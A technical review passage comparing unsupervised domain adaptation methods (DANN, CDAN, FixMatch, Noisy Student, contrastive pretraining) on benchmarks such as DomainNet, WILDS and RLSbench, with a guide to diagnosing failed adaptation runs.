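Ganin and colleagues reported one transfer on which DANN failed, from MNIST to SVHN. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, although adapting from SVHN to MNIST improved accuracy by 19 points. The features of the two domains overlapped much more when SVHN was the source. Ganin and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of SVHN, from which a network learns more general features. Subspace alignment also failed from MNIST to SVHN, and they knew of no unsupervised method that could succeed.

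However, Shu and colleagues' DANN later gained almost 20 points on the same transfer with normalised images. Their network was already 16 points better than Ganin and colleagues' before adaptation. The double-head method, which kept only a few source images, reached 37.5% with DANN. The starting features and image preparation therefore matter as much as the choice of datasets.

### DomainNet

DomainNet has about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches and very rough line drawings (Quickdraw). Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.3%. In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran CDAN with a ResNet-101 on all 30 source-target pairs. With Quickdraw as the target, accuracy was 10.4% from clip art, 5.6% from either photographs or infographics, and 5.1% from paintings. Accuracy was higher with sketches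 as the target, between 16.6% and 46.3%, as these are more careful drawings.

CDAN did better from Quickdraw to photographs (16.4%) than from photographs to Quickdraw (5.6%), even though photographs are far more varied than line drawings. This suggests that a diverse source is not enough. Quickdraw may be harder to recognise, whatever the source.

Huang and colleagues give no source-only accuracy for Quickdraw, so it is unclear from the low figures whether CDAN helped or did harm. They do give source-only accuracy for some other pairings, and CDAN is well ahead there. From photographs to sketches, for example, CDAN reaches 43.7% and the source-only model 20.0%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the source-only figures appear to come from another paper with a different set-up.

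Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, made a fairer comparison by training every method without ImageNet pretraining and with the same strong augmentation (random crops, colour changes and similar alterations of the training images). Living-17 and Entity-30 regroup ImageNet classes into broader ones, with different subclasses in the source and the target. The table gives target accuracy in percent. The last column is for contrastive pretraining, which has no adversary.

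| Dataset | Source labels only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 pairings | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| STL to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

DANN beat source-only training on three of the four, by 5 to 8 points. Augmentation had a larger effect on DomainNet, raising source-only accuracy from 26.7% to 37.7%. DANN with ordinary augmentation reached 38.4%, so a paper that used strong augmentation only with its new method could report a large gain that did not come from alignment.

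Adapted networks are also easy to fool with deliberately altered images. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Office-31, CDAN's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 34.7% under one standard attack and to 12.5% under a stronger one. Training on altered images during adaptation raised accuracy under the first attack to 59.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 69.9%. Their method trains CDAN as usual, freezes it, then trains a second network to reproduce its predictions on clean and altered images. This gave 88.0% on clean images and 84.9% under the stronger attack. They trained and tested on the same target images, so accuracy on new images could be lower.

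### WILDS with unlabelled data

DomainNet's shifts are changes of artistic style, whereas WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital or camera. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples across eight of these datasets and used them to compare adaptation methods with source-only training. They chose the settings using labelled validation data from a different distribution than either the source or the target, so no target labels influenced the choice.

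The table gives target results for the six datasets on which DANN was run. Noisy Student is a self-training method, and SwAV is a form of contrastive pretraining. All figures are percentages except the PovertyMap correlations, and higher is better throughout.

| Dataset | Measure | Source labels only | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | F1 score | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
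| FMoW, land use | Accuracy in worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | Accuracy | 82.0 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| PovertyMap, household wealth | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MolPCBA, activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
| Amazon, star ratings | Accuracy, 10th percentile of reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 | – | – |

DANN did worse than source-only training on all six datasets. The first two differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, and on iWildCam the unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones. The drops on the tumour, wealth and molecule datasets are large. On Camelyon17, accuracy also fell from 90.6% to 86.9% on the hospitals that supplied the labels, so the adversarial term reduced accuracy even where no adaptation was necessary.

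A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because the same code outperformed source-only training when adapting from photographs to sketches on DomainNet. The target data also contained more to learn, since accuracy on FMoW rose to 58.7% when Sagawa and colleagues supplied the true labels for the images that had been treated as unlabelled.

### RLSbench

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the class proportions between domains, which barely change in most adaptation benchmarks. They took 56 pairs of domains from 14 collections of images, text and tables, and resampled the target of each pair to different class proportions, which gave 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models on these pairs with 13 adaptation methods.

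They drew the new proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution,

p_T(y) ~ Dirichlet(α p₀(y)),

where p₀ holds the original target proportions and a smaller α gives a more severe shift. By this formula, with ten equally common classes, the share of each class has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for α = 10 and 24 points for α = 0.5.

With the original proportions or a mild shift, the adaptation methods often beat source-only training. At α = 0.5, every method except Noisy Student did worse than source-only training. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound predicts this for methods that align features, but self-training methods and methods that only adjust a trained network's normalisation layers failed too. DANN and CDAN did better with Tachet des Combes and colleagues' estimated class weights than without them, but still often fell below source-only training.

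Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source so that every class is equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, pseudo-label the target examples and resample them so that every predicted class is equally common.
3. Run one pass of the adaptation method on the resampled data, and return to step 2 until training ends.
4. Estimate the true class proportions of the target, multiply each class probability by the estimated share of that class, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

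For example, suppose the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9, and 9s are four times as common as 4s in the target. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the final probability of a 9 is 0.32 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.73.

Under large shifts in class proportions, the corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy. Without such a shift, they changed accuracy by less than 0.5 points, so they can be applied as a precaution with little risk to accuracy. With the corrections, the self-training method FixMatch did best on images and CDAN did best on tabular data, while on text no method beat source-only training with step 4 alone.

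Garg and colleagues also got higher accuracy from source-only networks than earlier papers did. They attribute this to better augmentation and settings, and cite a similar finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced the DomainBed benchmark in 2020. DomainBed tests *domain generalisation*, in which a network is trained on several domains without any target data, even unlabelled examples. Its results therefore cannot show how well DANN works when target images are available, but the warning about weak baselines applies to both tasks.

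### Two comparisons from 2026

These benchmarks are several years old, but newer results are just as mixed. In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which trained networks from random weights, DANN beat source-only training on all six Office-31 pairings. The largest gain, from 31.3% to 67.5%, was between webcam and SLR images, where the shift is small. Of six Office-Home pairings, DANN was better on two, worse on three and equal on one. CDAN was worse than source-only training on nine of the twelve pairings. Most accuracies were below 20%, so these experiments are weak evidence about networks that start from good features.

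In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tested adaptation on records of US mass shootings. The task was to predict an incident's severity, measured by the number of victims, from facts such as the type of place and the attacker's age. They trained on three curated databases and tested on a fourth, the Gun Violence Archive, which has 6,162 incidents but records five of the input features as "unknown" for every incident.

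Without adaptation, a classifier built from decision trees found none of the most severe incidents in the archive. Importance weighting and covariance matching found none either. DANN was the only adaptation method that found any, detecting 28% on average and 47% in its best configuration. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

DANN's result is very weak evidence for adversarial training. Only 2 or 11 incidents in the archive belong to the most severe class, depending on how Sharma and Sharma define it. Flagging every incident would give a precision of 0.0003 or 0.0018. DANN's average precision was 0.0019, so it did little better than flagging incidents at random. DANN also used a neural network instead of decision trees, and the same network was not tested without the adversarial term.

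Sharma and Sharma looked for the cause of the failure in two ways. First, they hid the five missing features in the curated databases as well. The decision trees had found between 54% and 80% of the severe incidents in those databases, but without the five features they found none. This is good evidence that the classifier depended on information the archive lacks.

Second, they corrected the predictions using the archive's true class proportions, and the classifier still found no severe incidents. They conclude that label shift alone does not explain the failure. But this test could hardly have come out differently, because the most severe class is much rarer in the archive than in the training data. The correction therefore lowered the probability of a class the classifier already never predicted.

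### Self-training

Self-training trains the classifier on pseudo-labelled target images, without requiring source and target features to match. The timing of the pseudo-labels seems to matter. FixMatch computes them in every batch from the start of training. It predicts the class of a slightly altered image, then trains the network to predict the same class for a strongly altered version. Noisy Student first fully trains a teacher network on the labelled source images, uses it to label the target images, and trains a student on both sets. The student then becomes the next teacher.

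On Camelyon17, FixMatch reached 71.0% and Noisy Student 86.7%, compared with 82.0% for training on source labels alone. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating the pseudo-labels frequently harms generalisation. FixMatch learns from the classifier's predictions early in training, when they are worst, while Noisy Student does not. But FixMatch did very well on DomainNet, so a method's success on changes of style does not reliably predict its success in a new hospital.

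Sagawa and colleagues tried Noisy Student on six WILDS datasets, and it beat source-only training on only two, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Both consist of images, for which good augmentations exist. There are no comparable ways to alter a molecule while preserving its properties.

### Contrastive pretraining without alignment

Contrastive pretraining learns features from unlabelled source and target images together, using a loss that gives altered versions of the same image similar features. A label classifier then learns from the source labels, usually while the features continue to train. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, this method did about as well as DANN on DomainNet and better on the other three datasets. Pretraining on additional DomainNet styles raised its average there from 44.9% to 51.7%.

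The features it learned were not domain-invariant. Given images of one DomainNet class from two domains, a classifier using these features misidentified the domain 7.5% of the time, compared with 13.6% using DANN's features. These errors correspond to proxy A-distances of 1.70 and 1.45, where 2 is the maximum. DANN's features were therefore also far from aligned, although DANN had improved accuracy.

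Shen and colleagues explain how features can transfer without alignment using four images: a sketch and a photograph each of a clock and a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. Augmentation can make the domains harder to tell apart, for instance by removing colour, and can do the same to the classes by cropping an image to a small detail. Suppose augmentation leaves an image's class and domain recognisable with probability 0.5, makes it look like the other domain with probability 0.2, like the other class with probability 0.2, and like the other class in the other domain with probability 0.1.

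The table lists three features that could distinguish the images. The last column gives the probability that augmentation preserves the feature's value minus the probability that it flips its sign.

| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Domain | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.2 |

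The class feature and the mixed feature are identical on the sketches, so a classifier could fit the source labels with either one, but the mixed feature is always wrong on the photographs, while the class feature is right. Johansson and colleagues' example with two coordinates has the same ambiguity, and alignment cannot resolve it. Contrastive pretraining can, because it favors features that augmentation rarely changes. If the network can represent only two of the class, domain and mixed features, it keeps the first two and drops the mixed one. A classifier trained on sketches then works on photographs, although the domain feature still separates the two domains perfectly.

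This requires augmentation to change both class and domain less often than either alone, and to leave both unchanged most often. Estimates on Living-17 and DomainNet satisfied the first condition. In a more direct test on Living-17, Shen and colleagues pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which should connect the two domains least. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. They also found that the directions separating classes in feature space were almost perpendicular to those separating domains.

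The explanation also suggests that the method will fail when no augmentation makes an image from one camera look like an image from another, because the unlabelled data then do not connect the domains. This may be why SwAV did worse than source-only training on iWildCam but gained 9 points on Camelyon17, where the augmentations include colour changes that resemble the differences in tissue staining between hospitals.

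### Finding the cause of a failed run

When adaptation does no better than source-only training, a developer can look for the cause before trying another method. The comparison should use the same network, augmentation and pretraining for both. Most checks for the cause also need some labelled target images, which the developer can hold out from training.

| Possible cause | What to look for | Test |
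|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The discriminator is almost perfect, and almost no gradient reaches the feature extractor | Replace gradient reversal with a flipped-label loss or a Wasserstein critic |
| Mismatched classes | Features are well aligned, but the classifier consistently confuses particular target classes | Train a new label classifier on the frozen features with target labels |
| Label shift | Features are well aligned, and the classifier predicts common target classes too rarely | Repeat the run with a target sample that has the source's class proportions |
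| Missing overlap | The domains are far apart before adaptation, and few target images start near the right class | Remove what the target lacks from the source, and test on held-out source data |
| Poor settings | Target accuracy varies widely between settings or stages of training | Choose the settings and stopping point with target labels |

A developer should measure alignment with a new discriminator trained on the frozen features. The discriminator from adversarial training may output 0.5 even when the domains are not aligned, because it is too weak or has not adapted to the latest features.

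Saturation and missing overlap between source and target features both produce an almost perfect discriminator. The size of the gradient doesn't distinguish them, because missing overlap usually causes the gradient to vanish. Replacing the discriminator's loss with a critic's loss is more informative. If the critic brings the features together and target accuracy rises, the gradient was the obstacle. If accuracy stays low even though the features now overlap, the critic has aligned target images with the wrong classes.

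Mismatched classes and label shift are also easy to confuse, because in both cases alignment is good but target accuracy is low. The direction of the errors helps distinguish them. Swapped classes produce errors in both directions, such as 1s labelled as 7s and 7s labelled as 1s. Under label shift, most errors go in one direction, with examples from classes that are more common in the target than in the source labelled as classes that are less common. If both problems occur together, restoring the source's class proportions removes only some of the errors.

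If a new label classifier does well on the frozen features, as in Johansson and colleagues' experiment, the features still contain the class information. If it does badly, the feature extractor may have discarded that information, or the inputs may never have contained it. Training the whole network on target labels would tell these cases apart, but requires many more labels. Hiding features in the source, as Sharma and Sharma did, takes less work when the developer knows which features are missing.

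A method's settings can account for much of its failure. When Garg and colleagues chose when to stop training by target accuracy instead of source accuracy, results improved by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. The 100 labelled target images that would expose swapped classes are too few to reliably detect a 2-point difference, since reducing the standard error of the accuracy to 1 point can take 2,500 images.

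The published evidence only partly explains the original failure from MNIST to SVHN. The gap between the two sets of features suggests saturation or missing overlap rather than aligned features with mismatched classes. Ganin and colleagues do not report the discriminator's accuracy or gradient size on this pair, so their results cannot distinguish saturation from missing overlap. Shu and colleagues got a better result with normalised images, which suggests that differences in brightness and contrast contributed to the failure.

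After the diagnosis, the labelled target images can also be used for training. Ganin and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on synthetic images, about 31,000 unlabelled photographs and 430 labelled photographs, ten for each class. Its error was lower than that of classifiers trained without the labelled photographs or without the unlabelled ones.
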